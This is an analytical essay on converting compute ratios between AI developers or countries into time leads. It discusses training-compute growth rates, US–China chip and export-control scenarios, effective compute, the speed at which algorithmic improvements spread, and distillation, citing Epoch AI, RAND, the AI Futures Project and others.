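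The slow period fits the evidence on compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, and that the larger GPT-4.5 was the exception. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation for the fast period: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used its accumulated hardware and research in a few quick steps.

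That is plausible, but the chart isn't enough to tell whether it's true. OpenAI plotted its results against dates, and Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis would be welcome. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data. The held-out sample of code was also small, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

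### Which growth rate to use

The best summary of compute growth in the largest training runs between 2020 and 2025 is still 4–5x a year. The rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4 falls within that range, as do most of Epoch AI's fits for recent frontier models. Rates of 3.5x and 6x are also worth testing. The low end covers Redwood Research's estimate and the slowdown that would follow if runs stopped getting longer, and the high end is the top of Epoch AI's current interval. Across this wider range, a tenfold compute ratio converts to a lead of 15 to 22 months, compared with 17 to 20 months at 4–5x.

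For a forward lag that extends beyond 2027, the lower half of the range is safer, unless developers start adding chips much faster. The compute behind the best models since GPT-4 has grown far more slowly than that of the largest runs, so no value of g in this range describes it. Before relying on 5x, someone comparing the compute of two such models should check when the leader's earlier models used as much compute as the follower's model, if those figures exist.

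## Which ratio goes with which growth rate

The growth rate of 4–5x a year describes the largest training runs. When people say that one country or company has "ten times the compute" of another, they may be comparing the largest run each has completed. Often they are comparing something else, such as all the AI chips in two countries, the chips each country bought in the past year, or the computing power or budget of two companies. These ratios can differ widely for the same two rivals, and each quantity grows at its own rate.

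OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are an extreme case of the company with more chips not having the larger training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI 615,000. That ratio of 2.8 puts OpenAI about nine months ahead if its chip count grows 4x a year. Yet by the speculative estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5, OpenAI was about 15 months behind in training compute.

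Budgets can mislead too, because companies pay different prices for computing power. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025, yet by the end of the year it was using about 70% as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, and notes that the Amazon chips it uses are relatively cheap. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates that in 2024 Google paid about $22,000 for the computing power of one H100, while Microsoft paid $39,000. At those prices, Google would have got 1.8 times as much computing power as Microsoft for the same budget.

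The same correction applies to countries. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies, and tentatively estimates that export controls made computing power 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies didn't pay that markup, their fourfold spending would have bought about 6.4 times as many chips.

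### Growth rates for chips, companies and training runs

The table gives recent growth rates for several quantities that people compare, and the lead that a tenfold ratio implies at each rate.

| What the ratio compares | Growth per year | Period | Lead for a 10x ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5x | since 2020 | 17 months |
| Computing power OpenAI uses | 4x | 2024 and 2025 | 20 months |
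| Largest single data center | 3.3x | since August 2024 | 23 months |
| World stock of AI chips | 3x | 2025 | 25 months |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 | 30 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.2x | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 35 months |

All the growth rates come from Epoch AI. Converting a ratio of chip sales with the growth rate for training runs gives a lead of 17 months, whereas the matching rate gives 30.

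The last row needs an explanation because Epoch AI originally used 2.2x a year as the growth of OpenAI's compute stock. It based that figure on spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. A dollar bought more computing power in the second year, so the stock grew faster than spending. OpenAI has since disclosed its data centers' power draw, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. After allowing for newer chips doing more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million in those two years, or about 4x a year. For comparisons between frontier companies, 4x is therefore a better choice than 2.2x.

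The stock of computing power is the sum of past sales. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The stock grew faster than that in 2025 because of the boom two years earlier, when quarterly sales grew roughly 6x in a year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, which fits that pattern. Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

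The formula can work well when the ratio and the growth rate describe the same thing. The record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months, so the 14 to 1 ratio between SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site is 3.8 doublings, or 27 months. The known dates give a similar figure. Horinger has the capacity of about 105,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's table of record holders shows Colossus 1 at 100,000 in early September 2024, 26 months before Epoch AI published the comparison. Using the growth rate of training runs instead would have given 20 months.

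### How training runs can outgrow the chip supply

A developer's largest run depends on how much computing power the developer has, what share of it goes to the run, and how long the run lasts. The growth factors multiply:

growth of runs = growth of the developer's computing power × growth of the share used × growth of run length

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share of the total. In 2025 the world's stock of computing power grew 3x and OpenAI's grew 4x, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. At that 4x rate, training compute would grow 5x a year if longer runs, or a larger share of OpenAI's computing power for each run, added only another 1.25x a year.

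None of these shares can exceed 100%, so the difference in growth rates can't last indefinitely. At 30% of peak speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.65 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. A run the size of Grok 4 would take 3% of that. If runs grew 5x a year while the chips grew only 2.5x, the share would double every year and reach 100% in about five years. In practice the limit would come sooner, because roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and much of the rest to experiments. If OpenAI gave a single run at most a quarter of a year's computing power, the difference in growth rates could last about three years.

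Epoch AI expected frontier developers to sustain 5x growth in this way for another one or two years, but it assumed that OpenAI's stock of chips grew 2.2x a year. With chips growing 4x a year, a leading developer can sustain 5x growth for longer before its own stock becomes the constraint.

The world's supply of chips would then limit growth instead. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world total. Sustaining 4x growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A forward lag that extends into the 2030s should therefore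 use a rate closer to 2.5–3x, even for training runs, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

The compute used in training runs can also grow more slowly than a company's total stock of compute. Dean forecast that the leading company would cut the share of its compute used for training from 40% in 2026 to 20% by the end of 2027, and give more to experiments. If the company's total compute grew 3.4x in a year while that share halved, its training compute would grow only 1.7x. At that pace, a tenfold ratio between training runs would take more than four years to cover. Dean's forecast is for a scenario in which AI systems do most of the research, not for ordinary conditions. But OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5, which shows that a company can have far more chips and still train a smaller model.

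### Scott Alexander's one to two years

The tenfold ratio in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post is between national stocks of chips. If both countries' stocks grow at the world's rate of 2.5–3x a year, China has the chips that the United States had 25 to 30 months ago. That lag is slightly longer than the one to two years in the post.

The range works better as an estimate of the lead in models. Alexander argues that a model's quality depends mainly on its training compute, so America's advantage in chips carries over to its models. If the largest American training run also uses ten times the compute of the largest Chinese one, growth of 5x a year gives a lead of 17 months, near the middle of the range. Alexander also describes the lead as half a generation to a full generation of models. Training compute grew 100-fold between early GPT generations, so a factor of ten is half a generation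 on a logarithmic scale.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) disputes that a national compute advantage carries over to training frontier models. It compares AI chips to factory equipment: a manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or sell them as widely. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China can set aside enough for a few very large runs. On this view, the national ratio mainly affects how many frontier companies a country can support and how widely it can deploy their models.

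The argument is sound in principle, but when it appeared, Chinese developers hadn't closed the gap in training compute. In early 2025, the largest non-Chinese training run used about eight times as much compute as the largest Chinese run, which was close to the national ratio. Alexander's assumption was therefore a fair approximation at the time, though it may not remain one.

The tenfold figure is uncertain and at the high end of published estimates. The AI Futures Project's national shares give a ratio of 5. RAND also describes US capacity as roughly ten times China's, but its chart gives the United States 77% of the total and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.2. At a growth rate of 3x a year, ratios from 5 to 10 correspond to a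 lag in chips of 18 to 25 months.

Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies roughly 1.3 million from other sources. Holding that 1.3 million fixed, China's total could be from 1.6 to 2.9 million. At a growth rate of 3x a year, the two ends of that range are more than six months apart.

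The calculated lag also depends on whether the ratio counts chips by owner or by user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, although Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad. Dean estimated that China's four largest technology companies owned 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, but that China as a whole used 14%, partly through data centers in Malaysia and Singapore. Using the second figure instead of the first shortens the lag by nearly five months at 3x a year.

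The post's main argument, that safety rules would hardly affect the race, holds at any of these growth rates. Alexander estimates that a large developer might spend $25 million on the required safety tests, about 0.1% of the low-end cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies suggested 1% instead, to allow for complexity, staff and delay, and Alexander adds another 1% for stricter rules later. These costs make training runs smaller, so the growth rate of training runs applies. The lead would shorten by two to five days at 5x a year, or by four to eight days at 2.5x.

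Alexander also considers the case where the estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such burdens. Ten successive increases of 10% multiply the cost of training by 2.6, which would take seven months off the lead at a growth rate of 5x a year. Delay is a bigger risk than cost, because waiting a month before training takes a full month off the lead, as much as a 14% rise in the cost of the run would.

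### The Institute for Progress ratios

Alexander's figures for chip exports come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). They compare the computing power each country would add during 2026, so they are ratios of flows. Alexander notes that the United States looks better in flows than in stocks, but later describes the change from 30x to 1.7x simply as a loss of compute advantage.

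The report expected American chip designers to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. Three-quarters would go to the United States and the rest to its partners. China would produce the equivalent of 167,000, and dividing the American share by that gives the ratio of 31. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is consistent with that figure. Smuggling would bring China another 276,000 and reduce the ratio to between 11.2 and 11.7, which Alexander rounds to 10.

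The other scenarios concern the B30A, a chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. The table uses the versions in which chipmakers can fill Chinese orders without taking chips from American buyers. The last two columns are illustrative and assume that the United States starts the year with ten times China's stock and triples its own.

| Scenario for 2026 | Ratio of chips added | Lag in chips added, at 2.5x a year | Ratio of stocks at year's end | Lag in stocks, at 3x a year |
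|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban, no smuggling | 31x | 45 months | 18x | 32 months |
| Export ban, with smuggling | 11.7x | 32 months | 11x | 26 months |
| Conservative B30A sales | 4.0x | 18 months | 5.0x | 18 months |
| Baseline B30A sales | 2.4x | 11 months | 3.2x | 13 months |
| Aggressive sales of all American AI chips | 1.6x | 6 months | 2.2x | 9 months |

If Chinese orders did displace American ones, the ratio in the baseline case would fall to 1.7x, and in the aggressive case China would add 1.1 times as much as the United States.

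The first lag is based on annual purchases. With no smuggling, China would need 45 months of growth at 2.5x a year to add chips as fast as the United States did in 2026. Measured backwards, the lag is closer to 38 months, because that period includes part of 2023, when sales were growing much faster.

The second lag is more useful for estimating what each country can do with its chips. One year's purchases make up most of the stock, so a change in export policy quickly changes the stock. In the illustration, one year of baseline B30A sales halves China's lag in chips, from 26 months to 13. The ratio of stocks still changes less than the ratio of purchases, because the older chips remain in use.

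Carnegie Endowment (2025) appears to treat a flow ratio as a stock ratio. Citing the Institute for Progress, it says unrestricted exports would reduce America's advantage in "installed" computing power from more than 10x to between 1.2x and 5x, but the institute's published ratios in that range are for chips produced in one year. Under the same assumptions as the table, flow ratios of 1.2x and 5x would leave stock ratios of 1.7x and 6x. Unrestricted sales would still remove most of the advantage, but at growth of 3x a year the shortest possible lag rises from two months to nearly six.

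The ratios also depend on the precision used to measure computing power. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but they make more errors. Nvidia's newest chips can use 4-bit numbers, while Chinese chips and Nvidia's older ones need at least 8 bits. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the American advantage in chips produced in 2026 at 21x when measured with 8-bit calculations and 49x with 4-bit ones, assuming no exports or smuggling. At a growth rate of 2.5x a year, using the higher figure adds 11 months to the lead. The lower figure was the better choice for training when the report came out, since no developer was known to be using 4-bit calculations for large training runs.

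### AI Futures Project's three to six months

The AI Futures Project expects China to trail by only three to six months, despite the fivefold national ratio, because progress depends on how much computing power a country gathers in a single project. At the time of writing, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips but didn't use all of them for AI. OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had barely 1%, so the ratio between them was at least as large as the national ratio.

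In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026. The effect on the ratio is

project ratio = national ratio × (leader's share of its country's chips / follower's share of its country's chips)

China puts two-thirds of its computing power into one national project, while the leading American project has between a fifth and just over a quarter of America's. The fivefold ratio between the countries therefore shrinks to between 1.5 and 2 for the two projects.

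The AI Futures Project doesn't say how it converted these shares into months, so the conversion at 5x a year is a reconstruction. It gives 3.0–5.2 months, which matches the published range well. But shares of the world's chips are stocks, and Dean's forecast for the same scenario has the leading company's computing power growing 3.4x a year. That rate gives 4.0–6.8 months, which is also close to the published range. Either match may be partly a coincidence, because the scenario also has China stealing model weights and assumes that algorithmic secrets leak.

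These calculations assume that both projects keep growing at the same rate, which a fully concentrated project would struggle to do. China's leading project grows extremely fast while the country is pooling its chips, but once the project has most of them, it can grow little faster than the national stock. Dean expects China's share of the world total to stay roughly constant, so the national stock would grow at the world's rate, which is 2.25x a year in the forecast. At that rate, the Chinese project would need 6 to 10 months to reach the American project's present computing power. Meanwhile, the American project could keep taking chips from other American companies.

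The short lag also depends on China pooling its chips, and there was little outward sign of that by late 2026. An October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI still covers six leading Chinese AI firms. If those six split China's 10% of the world's AI compute equally, each would have less than 2%, compared with 10–15% for OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI would then have six to nine times as much compute as each firm, which is a lead of 16 to 19 months at a growth rate of 4x a year. A single firm with half of China's total would be 6 to 10 months behind.

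## Effective compute and how quickly algorithms spread

The leads calculated so far are in computing power. A lead in capability is usually shorter, because the follower trains later and can use better methods. How much shorter depends on how fast methods improve and how soon the follower gets them.

### What effective compute measures

Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress in one number:

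effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, a 10²⁶ FLOP run this year is equivalent to a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run last year. An effective compute figure can't be interpreted without its reference date, but the date cancels out in the ratio between two developers' figures.

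*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early paper to use the term "effective compute". It considered how much compute developers would have needed to match the models of 2018 using the methods of 2012. By that measure, the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gave the idea a precise form. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra training text, and that both gains compound at a steady rate. After y years, a model with N parameters and D training tokens performs like an older one with N × nʸ parameters and D × mʸ tokens, where n and m are the yearly gains. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so

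effective compute = 6 × N × D × (n × m)ʸ

and the algorithmic progress factor, a, is n × m. Their fit to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 puts a a little under 3. The examples below use 3.

To use a single figure for effective compute, we must assume that an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues also tried models in which better methods change how steeply performance rises with scale, and these fitted the data almost as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the historical gain depended on scale, which would have favored developers with more compute.

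The single figure also assumes the same gain on every task and for every developer, and neither assumption holds very well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that between early 2023 and late 2024, the field's shared methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by a factor of 11 on hard mathematics problems. Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI that the 2024 paper's assumption of equal software quality at every company is clearly false and could have badly biased the estimated rate in either direction.

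Developers can also use the same gain in different ways, so two developers with equal effective compute could have quite different systems. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a speculative example for AI systems that already match top human experts. A tenfold gain might allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and somewhat more skilled.

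### When both sides have the same methods

Suppose the leader and the follower always use the same methods. The leader's effective compute today is C × A, where C is its training compute and A the efficiency gain so far. The follower has a compute disadvantage of R, but its compute grows by a factor of g each year and its methods improve by a factor of a. After s years its effective compute is

(C × gˢ / R) × (A × aˢ)

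Setting this equal to C × A and cancelling leaves (g × a)ˢ = R, so

lag in years = ln R / (ln g + ln a)

For a tenfold ratio, with g = 5 and a = 3, the lag is 2.303 / (1.609 + 1.099) ≈ 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. With raw training compute alone, it was 17.2 months. Over those 10.2 months, the follower's compute grows 3.9x and its methods become 2.5x as efficient, and these gains multiply to give the factor of ten. It then matches the leader's old model with about 39% of the compute the leader used.

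The formula also works for a follower whose compute doesn't grow, such as a university group on a fixed budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats these "compute-limited actors" separately from the large investors who push the frontier. With g = 1, ln g is zero and the lag is ln R / ln a. At a = 3, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present capability in 2.1 years, and one with a thousandth in 6.3 years. Dividing ln R by ln g alone would give no answer, since the group never carries out a training run as large as the leader's.

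### Adding a delay

Followers rarely get the leader's methods at once. The diffusion delay, d, is the time between the leader's first use of an improvement and the follower's. If d is constant, the follower's methods s years from now will be the ones the leader has s − d years from now, and the condition for catching up becomes

gˢ × a^(s − d) = R

Taking logarithms and solving for s gives

lag in years = (ln R + d × ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

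with d in years. A delay of six months lengthens the lag in the example to (2.303 + 0.5 × 1.099) / 2.708 ≈ 1.05 years, or 12.6 months. Each month of delay adds only about 0.4 months to the lag, because the follower's compute and methods keep improving while it waits.

With d = 0, this is the effective-compute formula again. If d equals the lag itself, then s − d is zero, so the algorithmic term drops out and the lag is ln R / ln g. In that case, when the follower matches the leader's present model, it is using exactly the methods the leader has today, so it needs as much compute as the leader used. The choice of denominator therefore implies an assumption about how quickly methods spread. Anyone who uses 5x a year to convert a tenfold compute ratio into a capability lead is assuming that methods take 17 months to reach the follower.

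| Diffusion delay (d) | Situation | Lag for R = 10, g = 5, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −25.2 months | Follower's methods are ten times as efficient as the leader's | None |
| −12 months | Follower's methods are three times as efficient | 5.3 months |
| 0 | Both have the same methods | 10.2 months |
| 6 months | Follower gets methods half a year late | 12.6 months |
| 17.2 months | Delay equals the lag | 17.2 months |
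| 24 months | Follower gets methods two years late | 19.9 months |

If the follower in compute has better methods than the leader, d is negative. When its methods are k times as efficient, d = −ln k / ln a. GPT-5 may be an example. It slightly outscored Grok 4, and speculative estimates put its training compute at less than a seventh of Grok 4's. If methods become 3x as efficient each year, OpenAI's would be at least 21 months ahead of xAI's for this pair of models.

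Improvements spread at different speeds, so d is an average weighted by each improvement's share of ln a. If half of ln a comes from published methods that the follower uses at once, and half from secret methods that take a year to reach the follower, then d is six months.

### Inventing better methods with less compute

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using compute more efficiently. These developers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps them more than the leaders.

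Ho sees some reasons why a shortage of compute could encourage invention. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the memory a running model needs, and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute. A developer with small training runs can also risk an untested method, since it loses less compute if the run fails.

But the leaders' advantages look larger. They have more compute to test whether a method still works at scale. They can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with plenty of compute have produced most of the largest innovations, including the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and reasoning models.

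The AI Futures Project also argues that China's two- to fourfold advantage in talent might not offset its fivefold disadvantage in compute. In its model of AI research, having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold because there isn't enough compute for their experiments. That result depends on the model's assumptions.

If a follower had to rely on its own inventions, its lag would probably grow. Suppose both sides start with the same methods, and the follower's become 2x as efficient each year while the leader's become 3x as efficient. If the leader has ten times as much compute and both sides' compute grows 5x a year, the lag starts at 12 months. Three years later, the leader's methods are 3.4 times as efficient as the follower's, and the lag is 18 months.

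### Copying the leader's methods

The AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets tend to leak because competitors can learn a lot by using a model, reading the documents published with it and hiring people who worked on it. It says this is why all the big American and Chinese companies are within about a year of each other.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways for an outsider to obtain a company's methods, with help from 20 experts in AI and security. A company can lock away a model's weights because they are one large file, but its methods exist in code, documents and the memories of its staff, and some of the most valuable ones are short enough to reveal in a phone call.

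Some methods are easier for outsiders to detect than others. Anyone who used a reasoning model could tell that it worked through problems before answering, but users may see no sign of a subtle training trick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years. They add that a stolen method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

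Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. These delays look short partly because they start at the release. According to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, OpenAI had kept the work secret for ten months by then. DeepSeek's delay is therefore about four months measured from o1's release, but as much as 14 months measured from OpenAI's first known work. For a tenfold compute ratio, the formula gives a lag of 11.8 months with the shorter delay and 15.9 months with the longer one. The shorter delay is appropriate for comparing released models, and the longer one for comparing what the companies have in-house.

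R1 did better than either calculation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. By those estimates, DeepSeek made up a factor of ten in efficiency within four months on the benchmarks where R1 matched o1. That would take 25 months at a steady 3x a year. Large innovations like this one arrive in jumps, which a constant a smooths out. R1 was also catching up with a model from the previous September. The AI Futures Project says R1 was probably behind Western models of its own date in performance for the price.

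In an older case from biology, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after it appeared and with little public information about how it worked. The team's version used roughly half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80% on a measure where the original scored 90%.

Buck and Anders, who work at Redwood Research, suggest that secrets are worth less than people think. They estimate that a well-connected outsider would learn about as much from a job inside a leading AI company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. A d of 2.5 months would add only one month to the lag. However, their estimate concerns information that is useful for AI safety, and they consider algorithms the least important part of it. Followers also need time to use a method after learning about it. Ho notes that a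 follower who understood a new model completely on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own. If so, d is at least three months for methods that become known only on release, which makes the lag at least 11.4 months in the running example.

Mertens and colleagues estimated company differences from 809 models, which gives another rough check on d. By their coefficients, OpenAI got about 1.5 times as much out of its compute as Alibaba's Qwen team, and 4.6 times as much as DeepSeek. At 3x a year, these advantages correspond to delays of 4 and 17 months. Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But the standard error on OpenAI's coefficient alone corresponds to a factor of more than seven in efficiency, so the data don't rule out a negative d. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models.

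The same paper attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which would leave little room for differences in method at the frontier. That share may be too high because it relies on an outside guess of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. Compute was still the main factor when the researchers left such guesses out.

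Leading companies copy too, by reading the academic literature, hiring from smaller competitors and studying open models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Ho doubts that copying favors followers enough to offset a tenfold compute gap, since MiniMax and Z.ai still need a lot of compute for their own experiments.

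### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation lets the follower learn from a stronger model, which the leader can't do in the same way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word originally referred only to training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible output.

If distillation lets the follower reach a given capability with k times less compute, the lag becomes

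lag in years = (ln R + d × ln a − ln k) / (ln g + ln a)

A factor of three equals one year of algorithmic progress at a = 3. It would cut the lag of a follower with a six-month delay from 12.6 months to 7.8.

Ho's estimate of a severalfold saving comes from a few imperfect comparisons. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the saving in pretraining compute was severalfold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed its best open rivals of similar size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Ho treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

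Distillation requires only modest amounts of data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Developers can also distill a model soon after its release. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers in Shanghai had trained a Qwen model on answers from o1, released two months earlier.

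The benefits shrink as the student gets smaller. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other tasks. If so, a lag measured on those benchmarks would be too short.

People disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. AsiaOne quotes an American official who says that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, supports the second view. It argues that training on another model's answers mostly gives a model a start, and that the large gains come afterwards, when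 the model practises on problems whose solutions a program can check. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that this practice can work without distillation, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples, as American companies do, but distillation is cheaper.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, adds that the effect of distillation is shrinking as developers focus more on reinforcement learning. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so losing access to it may matter less than expected. These are practitioners' judgements, and nobody has published a measurement for the current Chinese models. But the practitioners give specific technical reasons, while the official, as reported, gave none. A threefold saving may be an overestimate for models trained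 in late 2026.

### When the leader holds back or slows down

A leader can limit distillation by keeping its best models private. Anthropic did this for a time with its Mythos model, though it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Competition has generally pushed companies to release their models instead. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after pretraining, and they doubt it could wait that long now. They expect secrecy to return if one company gets well ahead by using AI for its own research. Ho suggests that a leader with more compute could also run more copies of its best model as researchers, which would widen the gap in methods even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

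The case for a large d goes back to *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in the Situational Awareness series on advanced AI. The essay observed that the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. It predicted that American companies would be years ahead of China if they protected their secrets, an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute. At the essay's own rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that is a delay of two to four years. A tenfold compute ratio would then mean a lag of 20 to 30 months, longer than the raw-compute formula gives. Reasoning models, the largest innovation since the essay, spread much faster than that. But the essay warned that poor security would give the advantage away, so their quick spread doesn't refute its estimate of the advantage from well-kept secrets.

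The formula also assumes that the leader keeps producing improvements for the follower to pick up, which is a problem if the leader slows down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They argue that planning for a slowdown requires knowing what the gap would be without the American contribution.

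The formula can give a rough answer. With a six-month delay, the follower catches up after 12.6 months, partly by using improvements that the leader makes during the next 6.6 months. If the leader stops its research today and the follower invents nothing itself, the follower gets the last of the leader's methods after six months and has to close the full tenfold gap with compute, which takes 17.2 months from today. If the follower can keep improving its methods 3x a year without help, it needs only 12.6 months. A real follower would probably fall somewhere in between.

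### Choosing the denominator

The growth of raw training compute is the right denominator for estimating when the trailing side will do a training run as large as the leader's, however fast methods spread. This estimate is the relevant one for a law or treaty that sets a limit in FLOP.

The growth rate of effective compute is the right rate for estimating when a follower will match a capability if methods spread immediately. It also gives the right answer if a delay in methods happens to be offset by other savings. For example, a follower whose methods are a year behind, but who needs a third as much compute because of distillation, has the same 10.2-month lag as one with no delay and no distillation. Otherwise, the formula needs an explicit term, d, for the delay in methods.

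The cases above suggest a d of roughly three months to a year for a well-equipped follower. However, there are few of them, and most concern famous innovations, which are the easiest to notice and copy. If the compute ratio is tenfold, g = 5 and a = 3, the lag is 11.4 to 15.1 months. A threefold saving from distillation would shorten it to between 6.6 and 10.2 months.

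## How fast algorithms and data improve

The examples so far have used the conventional algorithmic progress factor of a = 3, which may be too low for a follower trying to match an existing model. Most central estimates are between 2x and 20x a year, and the intervals around them are wider.

### Where "3x a year" comes from

The figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who wanted to know how much of the progress in language models came from better methods rather than larger training runs. They gathered results for more than 400 models on two sets of Wikipedia text and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. Researchers had tested models on these texts for years, so Ho and colleagues could compare old models with new ones. About 60% of the models came with the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and loss needed for the analysis. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how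 badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

The team then looked for the yearly improvement in methods that best explained why newer models had lower loss than older ones of the same size. It compared about 90 versions of the statistical model by leaving out one result at a time and checking how well the others predicted it. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. A halving time of T months converts to a yearly factor with

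a = 2^(12/T)

so 8.4 months corresponds to 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

| Version of the estimate | Halving time | Interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred model | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 2.7x (1.8–6.3x) |
| Preprint, ten best models pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 2.9x (1.6–256x) |
| Published version | about 8 months | 2–22 months (90%) | 2.8x (1.5–64x) |

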